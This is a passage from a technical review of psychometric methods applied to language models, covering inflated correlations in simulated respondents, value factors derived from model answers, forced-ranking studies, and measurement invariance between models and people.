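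The table compares the internal structure of the answers. The margin is the average correlation within subscales minus the average correlation between subscales of the same questionnaire. For the decision models, each answer is the probability-weighted average of the scale points, rounded to a whole number.

| Respondents | Average inter-item correlation | Variance on the first component | Margin | Median alpha | Phi |
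|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 263 employees | 0.22 | 28% | 0.16 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| The 100 simulated employees' real answers | 0.25 | 33% | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Median of 47 generative models | 0.36 | 49% | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Median of 14 decision models | 0.28 | 37% | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

In the generative models' answers, correlations within subscales exceed those between subscales by about as much as in human answers, so the subscales are still present. Something that all the items share raises both kinds of correlation. This worsens the HTMT because it is the ratio of between-subscale to within-subscale correlations. If correlations of 0.40 within subscales and 0.24 between them both rise by 0.20, the difference remains 0.16, but the ratio goes from 0.60 to 0.73.

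Decision models have an average correlation closer to the human one, but they separate the subscales less well because a single component accounts for 52% to 85% of the variance in their unrounded scores. The profile therefore moves a simulated employee up or down on nearly everything at once. An analyst who looked only at the average correlation or at alpha would prefer the decision models, even though their factors match the human ones less well.

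The generative models reproduce which items go together. The best model's pattern had a correlation of 0.78 with the pattern in the answers of the 100 employees alone, while a different set of 100 real employees averaged 0.73. Persona prompts achieved only 0.16 on the World Values Survey. The generative models are much larger and answer all the items together. They can also tell from the wording which items belong together, because items written for the same subscale resemble each other. The wording of the 175 World Values Survey questions gives fewer such clues.

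The method used to turn probabilities into answers changes the result. Rounding the average preserves more of the correlations but gives too little variety. Drawing one option at random according to the probabilities gives much more realistic variety, but lowers the match with the human correlations for every decision model, by more than half for seven of them. As with items asked in fresh conversations, the draws are independent, so correlations between answers can come only from the profile. Jev 1.13, the best decision model, matched the human pattern at 0.66 with rounding and 0.35 with random draws.

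Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė relate this to the work of Cummins, who found that settings for simulated samples that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another. A researcher who tries several settings and reports the one with the best alpha, or the most human-like correlation between two scales, can therefore get a sample that is worse in other respects. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend fixing and reporting the readout before scoring the answers.

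### Measurement error or missing differences between people

Researchers disagree about why simulated correlations are too strong. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, argue that the models are better respondents than people because they leave out the errors people make when filling in questionnaires.

Liu and colleagues used data from 816 Chinese participants who had answered a 20-item Big Five inventory and nine other questionnaires, covering subjects such as anxiety, resilience and coping with stress. The models saw one participant's 20 Big Five answers and predicted that person's answers to all the other items. The researchers plotted the correlations between the scales in the simulated data against those in the human data. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 became about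 0.43. All the models had slopes above 1. The slope was practically the same when the model predicted each item in a separate prompt, which is evidence against the idea that models inflate the correlations by repeating their earlier answers.

Random error in people's answers is one reason to expect such a slope. It reduces the observed correlation between two scales to the true correlation times the square root of the product of their alphas, the reverse of the correction applied to the Norwegian foundation scores. Liu and colleagues found an average alpha of 0.75 in the human answers and 0.87 in the simulated ones. If both scales had an alpha of 0.75, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.30 among people, while answers without random error would show the full 0.40.

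They support this account with two tests. When they kept only the 309 participants who had not answered too quickly, the human correlations became stronger, with a slope of 1.08 relative to the full sample. This supports the account but explains only a small part of the gap. When they added random noise to a model's predictions, the model's slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12. This result cannot distinguish between explanations, because independent noise weakens any correlation, whatever its cause.

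Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested the account on 272 Taiwanese students who had answered seven questionnaires. Each questionnaire in turn served as the persona, and the model predicted the answers to the other six, one item at a time. The 14 models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Small models had slopes below 1, so they understated the human correlations, and larger ones overstated them. After Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations for measurement error, models with at least 7 billion parameters still had slopes between 1.19 and 1.39.

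They report that the corrected slopes in the study by Liu and colleagues were close to 1.0, and suggest that the difference may come from the design, since Liu and colleagues always used the Big Five as the persona. The way the correction works may matter more. It adjusts the human correlations only and treats the model's answers as free of error, although their alpha was 0.87. The slope among the predicted scales in the study by Liu and colleagues was 1.41. Using the average alphas, a rough calculation gives

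$$1.41 \times 0.75 \approx 1.06 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.41 \times \frac{0.75}{0.87} \approx 1.22$$

The left figure corrects only the human side and seems to show that measurement error is the explanation. The right figure corrects both sides and leaves an excess of about a fifth, which is within the range that Hsu and colleagues found, so the two studies may agree more than they appear to.

Something other than error must account for the rest, and ordinary regression offers a candidate. Suppose a statistician predicts resilience from the 20 Big Five answers with the best possible linear formula, and the predictions correlate with people's actual resilience scores at $R$. The predictions then correlate with each predictor $x$ more strongly than the actual scores do:

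$$r_{x\hat y} = \frac{r_{xy}}{R}$$

If $R$ is 0.7, every such correlation is 1.43 times as strong as the real one, because the predictions contain only the part of resilience that depends on the predictors. Some of what they omit is measurement error. With an alpha of 0.75, error alone would limit $R$ to √0.75, or 0.87, and inflate the correlations by a factor of 1.15. The rest is real differences between people, such as their upbringing or health, that can't be predicted from 20 personality answers.

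Hsu and colleagues have evidence that prediction alone can inflate correlations. They collected it to test whether a statistical method for reading answers from a model's internal activations distorts correlations. They generated artificial data with the human correlations, added noise and applied the method. They recovered a slope close to 1 when the noise was weak and about 1.5 when it was strong. No language model was involved, so neither psychological insight nor careful answering can explain the steeper slope.

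The second Lithuanian audit also fits this explanation. When generative models answered repeatedly for the same employee, their answers varied far less than those of different real employees, as if the profile nearly determined a person's answers. But a regression on the profile fields predicted individual answers only 1.0% better than the answer frequencies of other employees did.

If models only removed measurement error, their correlations would estimate the true relations between values better than the raw human correlations do. If they also leave out real differences between people, their correlations are stronger than those between human values would be even with perfect measurement. Comparing maps of the Schwartz circle would not reveal this, because the comparison depends little on how strong the correlations are.

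### Narrow answers do not by themselves raise alpha

In their first audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė give a third explanation, range restriction. The standard deviation of the simulated answers to an item was typically 0.55 times the human one on the performance items and 0.47 times on the work engagement items. They write that this inflates alpha because less variable answers are more consistent.

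The formula for alpha doesn't support this as a general rule. Halving every respondent's distance from the average answer cuts all variances and covariances to a quarter and leaves alpha unchanged. The effect on alpha depends on which part of the variation shrinks. In the table, each of the three items has a variance of 1 from the shared trait and 1 from item-specific influences.

| What is halved | Standard deviation of an item | Inter-item correlation | Alpha |
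|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Differences in the trait | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Item-specific differences | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The two middle rows have an equally narrow spread of answers but very different alphas. Psychologists usually worry about the case in the second row, where alpha falls, as it does when they test only people who are alike in the trait.

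Across the 14 decision models in the second audit, item standard deviation correlates with alpha at about 0.83, so models with narrower answers tend to have lower alphas. The two versions of Decider, whose answers varied about a quarter as much as human answers, had alphas of 0.58 and 0.60. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a generative model, showed the same pattern, with an item standard deviation 0.28 times the human one and an alpha of 0.72, below the human 0.81. Rounding probably contributes, because when a model's answers barely vary, rounding them to whole scale points turns much of the remaining variation into noise.

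The high alphas of most generative models therefore mean that their item-specific variation has shrunk more than the variation the items share. We would expect this if the model infers a general impression from the profile and leaves out the particular reasons a real person has for agreeing with one item and rejecting the next.

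## Value dimensions extracted from models' own answers

Most of the tests so far start from a human structure, such as the Schwartz circle or the five moral foundations, and check whether model answers fit it. Answers that fit poorly may still have a structure of their own. Some researchers have therefore derived the number and content of the dimensions from the answers. The results still depend on the respondents, the questions and how the researchers turn the answers into numbers.

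### Five factors from 123 value words

Psychologists have long derived traits from vocabulary, assuming that a language has words for the differences between people that matter to its speakers. They collect words from dictionaries, ask people to rate themselves on each word and factor-analyse the ratings. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to language models in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*.

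Ye and colleagues began with text that models had written in earlier studies, such as replies to requests for advice. One language model picked out the sentences that express a value, and another named the values behind each sentence. They added words from an earlier project that had asked models to list their own values, for a total of 1,183 different words. They then removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent word each time, which left 123.

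The 693 respondents were 33 models, each run under 21 different prompts. Each respondent answered 123 requests for advice, one written for each value word. A judge model then estimated from the answers how strongly the respondent favoured each value. Its estimates match psychologists' judgments about 90% of the time. Since no respondent rates itself on a scale, a habit of choosing high numbers can't affect the results.

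Ye and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the 693 rows. The variance explained by successive components levelled off at the fifth or sixth, and they kept five because these were the most reliable. They also dropped words that did not load clearly on one factor.

| Factor | Words with the highest loadings | Alpha | Strongest correlations with Schwartz values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 | benevolence 0.65, universalism 0.41 |
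| Risk-Taking | challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 | security −0.78, conformity −0.72 |
| Rule-Following | realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 | security 0.62, conformity 0.42 |
| Self-Competence | confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 | achievement 0.66, stimulation 0.31 |
| Rationality | objectivity, evidence-based, logic | 0.72 | universalism 0.47, hedonism −0.27 |

The alphas partly reflect how many words each factor has. Risk-Taking has 24 words and an alpha of 0.92, which together imply an average correlation of 0.32 between words. Rationality has a lower alpha but only four words, which implies a higher average correlation of 0.39.

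The last column shows that much of this system rearranges Schwartz's values. Risk-Taking correlates at 0.49 to 0.60 with self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, and at −0.57 to −0.78 with tradition, conformity and security. This is the contrast between openness to change and conservation, one of the two main axes of the Schwartz circle. Rationality is the only factor without a correlation above 0.5. Ye and colleagues interpret it as a difference between models and people, and connect it with models being more rational than people in many situations. But a high average level of rationality wouldn't produce a factor, which appears only if some respondents favour objectivity, evidence and logic more than others do.

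### The fit against Schwartz's system

Ye and colleagues tested their five factors by confirmatory factor analysis on the half of the data they had not used to build them. For comparison, they used an embedding model to assign the value words to Schwartz's values by similarity of meaning, then fitted one model with his ten values and another with his four broader groups.

| Model | CFI | RMSEA | Implied RMSEA of the baseline |
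|---|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Schwartz, four groups | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Schwartz, ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

They conclude that their system fits better. It has the highest CFI of the three models but also the worst RMSEA, and none of them comes close to the usual cut-offs of 0.90 for CFI and 0.08 for RMSEA.

The last column, which is not in their results, helps to explain why the two indices disagree. Only the CFI depends on a baseline in which no words correlate. With many words, the model and the baseline have nearly the same degrees of freedom, and one can estimate the baseline's RMSEA from the two published figures:

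$$\text{RMSEA}_{\text{baseline}} \approx \frac{\text{RMSEA}}{\sqrt{1-\text{CFI}}}$$

The baseline contains no factors, so it should be the same for all three models if they describe the same words. It differs, and the words in the five-factor analysis evidently correlate more strongly than those in the other two, probably because Ye and colleagues had dropped the words that loaded poorly on their own factors. Part of their advantage in CFI would then come from the choice of words and not from the grouping.

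The held-out half is also not fully independent unless the split kept each model's answers together, because the same model could otherwise appear in both halves under different prompts. The test is demanding for Schwartz's theory, since Schwartz and Cieciuch avoided fitting a single statistical model to all the values even with human respondents.

### What the prompts and the judge contribute

Of the 21 prompts, one was the standard "You are a helpful assistant" and the other 20 were the value anchors with which Rozen and colleagues had obtained the Schwartz circle. So only 33 of the 693 respondents answered without an anchor. Ye and colleagues defend the anchors by arguing that changing settings such as temperature hardly changes which values a model expresses, and that companies commonly assign roles to the models they offer to the public.

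Both points are reasonable, but as with the Schwartz circle, the anchors alone can make related words correlate across the 693 rows, even if the models have identical values without a prompt. Ye and colleagues could check this with their existing data by subtracting the 33 models' average score for each word and prompt from each model's score. This would leave the differences between models and between their reactions to the same prompt. If Risk-Taking and Rule-Following still appeared, the anchors alone would not explain them.

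The judge is another possible source of structure. It scores every respondent on all 123 words from the same set of answers. If it scores "equity" and "equality" as nearly the same, their scores will rise and fall together whatever the respondents wrote. Pellert and colleagues got much of the human value structure from the wording of questionnaire items alone, so the judge's associations between words could plausibly produce much of the structure here. A second judge trained on different data, or human ratings of a sample of answers, would show how much.

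As evidence that their factors are robust, Ye and colleagues report results for 17 models measured under the standard prompt with two different sets of questions. Within each model, they correlated the five factor scores from one set with those from the other. The correlation averaged 0.87, although it was only 0.19 for one older Mistral model. This shows that most models rank the five factors similarly on both sets, but it doesn't show that the factors themselves are robust. Nearly all chat models probably rank social responsibility above risk-taking, which would be enough to produce high correlations.

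### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not use the questionnaires' own scoring. The questionnaires covered values, personality, anxiety, emotion, religion, prejudice and well-being, and included the MFQ-30 and a 30-item Schwartz questionnaire. The main prompt did not mention who the respondent was, and they sent each item in a separate request at temperature 1.

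They gave each model one score per questionnaire, based on the main factor in the models' own answers rather than on the human subscales. In a principal component analysis of the resulting table of 50 models by 45 questionnaires, the first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second explained 12.0%. Thirty-two of the 45 questionnaire scores had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with the first component.

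Plisiecki and colleagues call one dimension the Pinocchio dimension because it seems to reflect how readily a model claims to have human experiences. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.3, and a small Cohere model had the highest, 8.1. Models from the same company can score very differently, as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (−7.5) did.

They support this reading with three kinds of evidence. In an analysis of word meanings, items associated with high scores tended to concern bodily symptoms and distress, though meaning explained only 7% of the differences between items. They also asked the same models to answer as a typical human and looked for items on which this made the models disagree less. The average of the neutral answers to these items correlated at 0.86 with the component. Finally, three psychology interns rated 300 items without knowing the hypothesis. Items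 about inner life correlated more positively with the component, and socially desirable items more negatively. Together, the six properties the interns rated explained 22% of the differences between items, and social desirability had a larger coefficient in absolute size than inner life (−0.41 against 0.23).

The correlation of 0.86 is weaker support than it looks, because response bias could also produce it. The averaged score gives every item a positive weight, so a model that rates everything high gets a high score whether or not the items concern experience. Response bias can't be the whole explanation, though, because a uniform bias would make nearly all items correlate positively with the component, and some, such as items about impulsivity and loneliness, correlate negatively.

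The component may instead separate models that answer as if they were people from models that answer as software. One of the items most strongly associated with it, "I consider the people I work with to be my friends", describes a social situation more than an inner experience. The interns rated how much each item depends on human circumstances, but their agreement was too low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10) for the ratings to confirm or rule out this explanation.

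The size of the component also depends on the choice of questionnaires. Several measure anxiety, distress or trouble with emotions, which tend to go together in people too. Plisiecki and colleagues write that a dimension running from admitting to inner experience to agreeing with socially approved statements seems uncharacteristic of human answers. They tentatively attribute it to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But for their human comparison, they used the same 50 models imitating a typical person. Testing the claim would require giving the same 45 questionnaires to a few hundred people and analyzing their answers in the same way.

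The results for individual questionnaires bear more directly on value scores. The procedure found two factors in the MFQ, where the theory has five, and three in the Schwartz questionnaire. These counts are uncertain because few models were analyzed. The MFQ analysis used the 34 models that gave usable answers to all 32 items, including the two attention items, and the Schwartz analysis used 35. The two MFQ factors might correspond to the two clusters of foundations among Norwegians, but the number of factors alone doesn't establish this.

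The Gavagai scale, one of the 45 questionnaires, has eight items built around a meaningless word. Psychologists use it to show that a questionnaire about nothing can produce orderly statistics. The models' answers to it also yielded two factors, the first of which accounted for 28% of the variance, compared with 24% for the MFQ and 20% for the Schwartz questionnaire. These comparisons are rough because the questionnaires differ so much in length, but the results show that model answers can yield factors even when the items measure nothing.

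### Items about chatbot behaviour

Human items may simply ask about things that don't distinguish models. The items that Contreras wrote about chatbots avoid this problem. He started from 12 tendencies that vary between chatbots, wrote 20 direct statements for each and let the answers of his 25 models determine the grouping. These are his five factors:

| Factor | Items | Alpha | A high score means |
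|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 0.97 | adapts and engages |
| Deference | 26 | 0.97 | stays in scope, withholds judgment |
| Guardedness | 16 | 0.94 | refuses ambiguous requests |
| Boldness | 10 | 0.93 | original, opinionated |
| Verbosity | 19 | 0.94 | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers |

These alphas imply average inter-item correlations between 0.45 and 0.59. In the original human data, the average was only 0.24 to 0.32 for four of the five MFQ foundations and 0.47 for Purity. Yes-saying affects the model alphas less than it would affect those of a value questionnaire, because Contreras reverse-keyed about half of the statements. But selection raised them, since he kept only the 100 items out of 240 that loaded strongly on a single factor. They also come from model averages over many runs, which removes most of the random variation that lowers alpha among people.

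Contreras also had to choose the number of factors. A standard procedure suggested 19, but he regarded most of these as small by-products of the method, so he compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. His strongest evidence is that at least 90% of the items stayed on their original factors when he removed any one developer's models. The exception was Verbosity, whose loadings changed considerably without OpenAI's four models (a Tucker's phi of 0.61).

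By contrast, the high agreement between the two halves of Contreras's data comes from splitting the runs of the same 25 models. It shows that each model answers consistently, but a different set of 25 models could still produce different factors. The structure also depends on the format of the questions. For the same 12 tendencies, Contreras wrote additional items in which the model chooses between four reactions to a situation. The models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on the direct statements, with an average correlation of −0.07.

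### Ranking 140 moral statements

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, replaced ratings with a forced ranking. They used Q methodology, in which every respondent sorts the same statements into columns of fixed size. Their 140 statements cover Schwartz's 19 values, and they also labelled each statement with the moral foundations it expresses. The columns run from −4 for the lowest priority to +4 for the highest:

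| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

People placed the statements on the scale themselves, whereas the models ranked all 140 by priority and a fixed rule assigned the first eight to +4, the next twelve to +3, and so on.

Forced ranking removes uniform response bias because adding the same amount to every statement doesn't change their order. Every completed sort contains the same 140 numbers, which add up to zero, so the average can't differ between respondents. Centring also equalises the averages, but forced ranking removes the effect of a preference for extreme answers as well, because the columns fix the spread. It also preserves differences between values that centred ratings lose when a biased respondent reaches the end of the scale.

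Ranking forces a respondent to express preferences even where it has none. A model that would rate 30 statements as equally important still has to put them in some order, perhaps the order in which the prompt lists them. A ranking also can't show how much a respondent cares about the set as a whole.

To analyse the human answers, Zheng and colleagues correlated people instead of items. Since all sorts have the same mean and the same spread, the correlation between two people depends only on the differences $d_i$ between the columns in which they put each statement:

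$$r = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{1280}$$

If two people sort the same 140 statements into columns, placing 100 of them one column apart and the other 40 in the same column, their sorts correlate at 0.92. Factors extracted from such correlations represent viewpoints that groups of people share, not groups of items.

The 35 participants lived in 22 countries and fell into three viewpoints: "Empathic Protection" (22 people), "Civic Decency" (8) and "Liberty & Accountability" (5). Leaving out one person at a time barely changed these viewpoints, but that doesn't show that they would appear in another group of 35. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reference for this sample and these statements, not as a universal human structure.

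They then tested 12 models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, running each ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7. For each model and temperature, they ran a principal component analysis on the ten sorts and used the first three components to give each statement a position in three dimensions. A statement's human position is its scores in the three viewpoints. They compared the model and human positions by rotating one set onto the other and correlating the coordinates, and separately by correlating the distances between all pairs of statements.

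The results differ considerably between model families, and some models' results change with temperature while others' do not. Departures from the human structure are local, so a good overall score can hide poor agreement on parts of the Schwartz circle. Regions with fewer than eight statements were not scored. With 140 statements for 19 values, the average value has about seven, so single values often cannot be compared and the local results mainly concern broader regions.

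Models also differed substantially in how stable their answers were across repeated runs. Some conditions, including some with the two Qwen3 models, produced almost the same ranking every time. Zheng and colleagues point out that stability doesn't imply agreement with people, since a model can consistently differ from them. Assigning columns instead of using exact ranks made little difference, but rewording the prompt changed the results noticeably.

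The comparison of positions has a more basic weakness, because a principal component analysis normally subtracts each statement's average over the runs before it looks for components. The components therefore describe how the ten runs differ from one another, whereas the human viewpoints describe which statements people rank highest and lowest. If a model sorted the statements exactly as the Empathic Protection viewpoint does in every run, the ten runs would be identical, there would be no components, and the alignment score would be undefined. With slight random variation, the score would exist but would depend on which statements happened to change places.

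Zheng and colleagues mark conditions with too little variation as degenerate and score them instead by the highest correlation between the model's average sort and any of the three viewpoints. This simpler score measures more directly whether a model has human-like priorities, and it would be the better main measure for all 12 models.

### Whether the structures agree

The four studies don't find a common set of dimensions. Ye and colleagues and Contreras both report five factors, but that number depends on when they chose to stop extracting factors, and the factors' names have little in common. The three human viewpoints of Zheng and colleagues can't match any of these factors directly, because the viewpoints group people. Plisiecki and colleagues found a single axis, the Pinocchio dimension, partly because they reduced each questionnaire to one score before looking for what the questionnaires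 share.

The three structures that come from differences between respondents resemble one another more loosely, in that each contains a broad dimension with the behaviour expected of a good assistant at one end. In the study by Ye and colleagues, Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with Risk-Taking, and the same three predict higher scores on a safety benchmark. Contreras describes Responsiveness as a broad "good assistant" factor that draws on 11 of his 12 starting tendencies. The Pinocchio dimension has socially desirable answers at its lower end. A shared dimension is plausible because developers train all these models toward similar conduct, with varying success.

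The differences between the structures mostly follow from what each study asked. Contreras worded his items to avoid inner states, writing "I tend to" instead of "I feel", so his factors could not include a dimension of claimed experience. Requests for advice could not produce such a dimension either. Anchors that name values produce factors that resemble values. This is a reason to treat each set of factors as a summary of how particular models responded to particular materials.

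Contreras and Plisiecki et al. have both published their data, and at least one model, Llama 4 Maverick, appears in both samples. Researchers could test the resemblance between Responsiveness and the Pinocchio dimension directly by giving both instruments to the same few dozen models. A strong correlation would be evidence of a real common dimension, because the instruments share neither items nor scoring. A correlation near zero would suggest that at least one of the two dimensions is an artifact of its instrument's items.

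## What a subscale score means when invariance fails

Most studies score model answers on the human subscales, whatever dimensions the answers themselves have, and compare the results with human averages. A typical finding is that a model scores higher on Authority than people do. The two averages are enough to show this difference in scores, but concluding that the model values authority more than people do also requires the items to work the same way in the model as in people.

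### The parts of a score gap

In the factor model, a group's expected score on a subscale is $\nu + \lambda\kappa$, where $\nu$ and $\lambda$ are the intercept and loading averaged over the subscale's items, and $\kappa$ is the group's average on the factor. The gap between models ($M$) and people ($P$) is then

$$\bar x_M - \bar x_P = (\nu_M - \nu_P) + (\lambda_M\kappa_M - \lambda_P\kappa_P)$$

The second bracket mixes how strongly the items depend on the factor with how much each group cares. It splits into two parts:

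$$\lambda_M\kappa_M - \lambda_P\kappa_P = (\lambda_M - \lambda_P)\,\kappa_M + \lambda_P\,(\kappa_M - \kappa_P)$$

Only the last term concerns the value itself, so the claim about Authority assumes that the other two, the intercept gap and the loading gap, are zero or small. The table shows four invented cases on the 0–5 scale of the MFQ-30.

| What differs | Intercept (people / models) | Loading | Factor mean | Score | Gap |
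|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 2.5 / 2.9 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 1 / 1 | 3.3 / 3.7 | +0.4 |
| Factor mean | 2.5 / 2.5 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 1 / 1.5 | 3.3 / 3.7 | +0.4 |
| Loading | 2.5 / 2.5 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 1 / 1 | 3.3 / 2.9 | −0.4 |
| Loading | 2.5 / 2.5 | 0.8 / 0.4 | −1 / −1 | 1.7 / 2.1 | +0.4 |

Both rows show the same scores, with a gap of 0.4 between models and people. In the first row, the two groups have the same latent mean on authority, and an intercept difference of 0.4 produces the gap. In the second row, the models have a higher latent mean.

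A test of scalar invariance can't always distinguish these two cases, because it only detects intercept shifts that differ between items. With equal loadings, if three of the six items shift by 0.8 and the others don't, the average gap is still 0.4, but no change in the factor mean can reproduce that pattern, so the test rejects invariance. If all six items shift by 0.4, a higher factor mean fully explains the gap, and the test doesn't reject invariance.

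Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, found what looks like a measurement bias that an invariance test missed. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round of the European Social Survey replaced interviewers with self-completed questionnaires. Reported trust in other people and in politics fell sharply in those countries and recovered in the next round. The test found fewer unequal parameters in that round than in the rounds before and after (for social trust, 6.9% compared with 7.6% and 11.4%). It probably missed the change because the absence of an interviewer lowered all the trust items by similar amounts. A language model's response bias also shifts all items in the same direction, so a value questionnaire with only forward-keyed items could pass the test and still give misleading averages.

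One set of answers from a single model isn't enough to estimate that model's own intercepts and loadings, so anyone who reads its score as a value is relying on the human ones. Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows that, even with full scalar invariance, one model can be compared with one person only if the two groups also have equal factor means and equal reliability. Suppose that people average 3.3 on Authority, a group of models averages 4.3, and the reliability is 0.74 in both groups. If a person and a model both score 4.5, the best estimate of the person's score without measurement error is 3.3 + 0.74 × 1.2, or about 4.2, and the best estimate of the model's is 4.3 + 0.74 × 0.2, or about 4.4.

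### What one can still say after each failure

When only the intercepts differ, researchers can still compare how Authority relates to other variables in models and in people. They can't assume that a difference in average scores reflects a difference in Authority itself, but they can ask how large an intercept gap would have to be to explain it. A gap of 0.4 points is within the range of response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured on other questionnaires, 0.15 to 0.99 points, but a gap of two points is outside it.

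Comparing two models requires them to have the same intercepts, even if those differ from human intercepts. Response bias breaks this condition because each model's bias acts like its own intercept. Sühr and colleagues warn against taking invariance between models for granted, using the knowledge test MMLU as an example. It has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so fine-tuning a model on law raises its average without making it more intelligent in general. Similarly, training a model to condemn cruelty might raise its answers to the Care items that mention cruelty and leave the others unchanged.

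Unequal intercepts do less harm to comparisons within one model if they shift every subscale by the same amount. Suppose people average 3.7 on Care and 3.3 on Authority, and a model averages 4.1 and 3.7. Care is 0.4 above Authority for both, so the model has the human profile at a higher level. A higher Care score alone does not show that the model values care more than authority, because some statements are easier to agree with than others. Invariance between groups does not establish that the Care items are as easy to agree with as the Authority items. It is safer to compare the model's gap between Care and Authority with the human gap.

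Unequal loadings cause more problems. In the last two rows of the table, models and people care equally, but the models score lower when both groups care a lot and higher when both care little. The direction of a relationship is still comparable if all the loadings are positive, so we can say that Authority and sexism rise together in both groups, but not that the link is stronger in one. Two models with different loadings can also be ranked in the wrong order. If both intercepts are 2.5, a model with a loading of 0.4 and a factor level of 1.5 scores 3.1, below the 3.3 of a model with a loading of 0.8 and a factor level of 1. If a persona prompt raises a model's Authority score by one point and its Care score by half a point, the prompt may have changed both values equally.

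The size of the distortion in a subscale score depends on its items' average loading, so a failed invariance test doesn't always matter much. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared the item loadings of a 44-item personality inventory between people and simulated versions of them. Five of the eight neuroticism items had significantly different loadings. The human loading was up to 0.20 lower on some items and up to 0.11 higher on others. If the comparison used recoded answers for the reverse-keyed items, these differences nearly cancel, and the average loading differs by only 0.03.

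When the structure fails, the models' answers have no common Authority factor, so there is no $\kappa_M$ to compare. The score is still the average of six answers. The MFQ-30 asks about obeying a commanding officer and about different roles for men and women, but a model may endorse the first and reject the second. Two models can both average 3, one by answering 3 to everything and the other by answering 5 to half of the items and 1 to the rest. Researchers can compare a model with people or with other models only item by item. Within one model, an "Authority" score higher than a "Care" score means only that the model agreed more with one list of statements than with another.

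Some studies limit themselves to such descriptions. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) places models' personality scores within the distribution of scores from 603,322 people and gives the range of the middle 95% of human scores. It explicitly does not assume invariance or that the traits mean the same thing in models and people. This is a sound way to report the numbers, though readers may still take a score inside the human range as a sign of a human-like personality.

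### The argument against using human tests

Sühr and colleagues explain why average scores close to human averages don't show that a model has a human-like personality. On a five-point personality inventory, human averages for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. A respondent who gives the same answer $c$ to every item scores $(c + 6 - c)/2 = 3$ on any trait with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. A model that did this, ignoring the content of the items, would therefore look like an average person. Sühr and colleagues also apply the psychologist Paul Meehl's principle that only tests that a theory could easily have failed support it. Comparing averages is not such a test, because researchers can take similar averages as proof of a human-like personality and different averages as proof of a different personality.

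They compare this with early research on saliency maps, images meant to show which parts of a picture a neural network relied on. The maps looked convincing until researchers produced similar ones from networks with random weights.

The argument also depends on how psychologists make a test. They write items for a certain population, collect answers from a sample of it, fit a factor model, and drop or rewrite items until the model fits. The resulting scores have a meaning for that population. Language models are not part of that population, so the loadings may not carry over to them. Even if the loadings did, the trait might not, because the theory of human personality summarises regularities in how people with bodies and social lives think, feel and behave. Sühr and colleagues therefore regard invariance as necessary for comparing scores between people and models. They recommend new tests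 built around the ways models actually differ.

They accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably if the models were trained on the same data. They also worry about the public taking the human labels literally. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the chatbot company Character.ai argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech, and they fear that talk of human-like traits will help firms shift blame to their products.

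Their argument is convincing against claims that a model has a human trait, but less so against claims that a model's answers predict something useful. Ye and colleagues take a middle position in their review of the field. They define a value in a language model as a systematic pattern in its responses, not an inner state, but they hold that studies that only administer a scale and report the scores have limited scientific value.

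### The case that invariance matters less than it seems

Researchers who compare countries have argued about the invariance requirement for years. *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2021) contends that invariance tests often fail for reasons unrelated to how people understand the items.

Their main reason is arithmetic. On a scale from $a$ to $b$, the variance of answers with mean $m$ cannot exceed

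$$(m - a)(b - m)$$

On a six-point scale, an item's variance can be as high as 6.25 when the average answer is 3.5, but no higher than 0.49 when the average is 5.9. An item that nearly everyone endorses therefore has little room to vary with other items. Suppose that in one country an item about equality averages 5.9 and a related item averages 5.0, while in another country both average 3.5. The equality item's loading will probably drop relative to the related item's in the first country, even if everybody understands both items the same way. The invariance test then fails because the countries differ in what they value, which is the difference researchers wanted to measure. *Against the Mainstream*, a 2023 rejoinder to critics, presents a mathematical proof of this effect.

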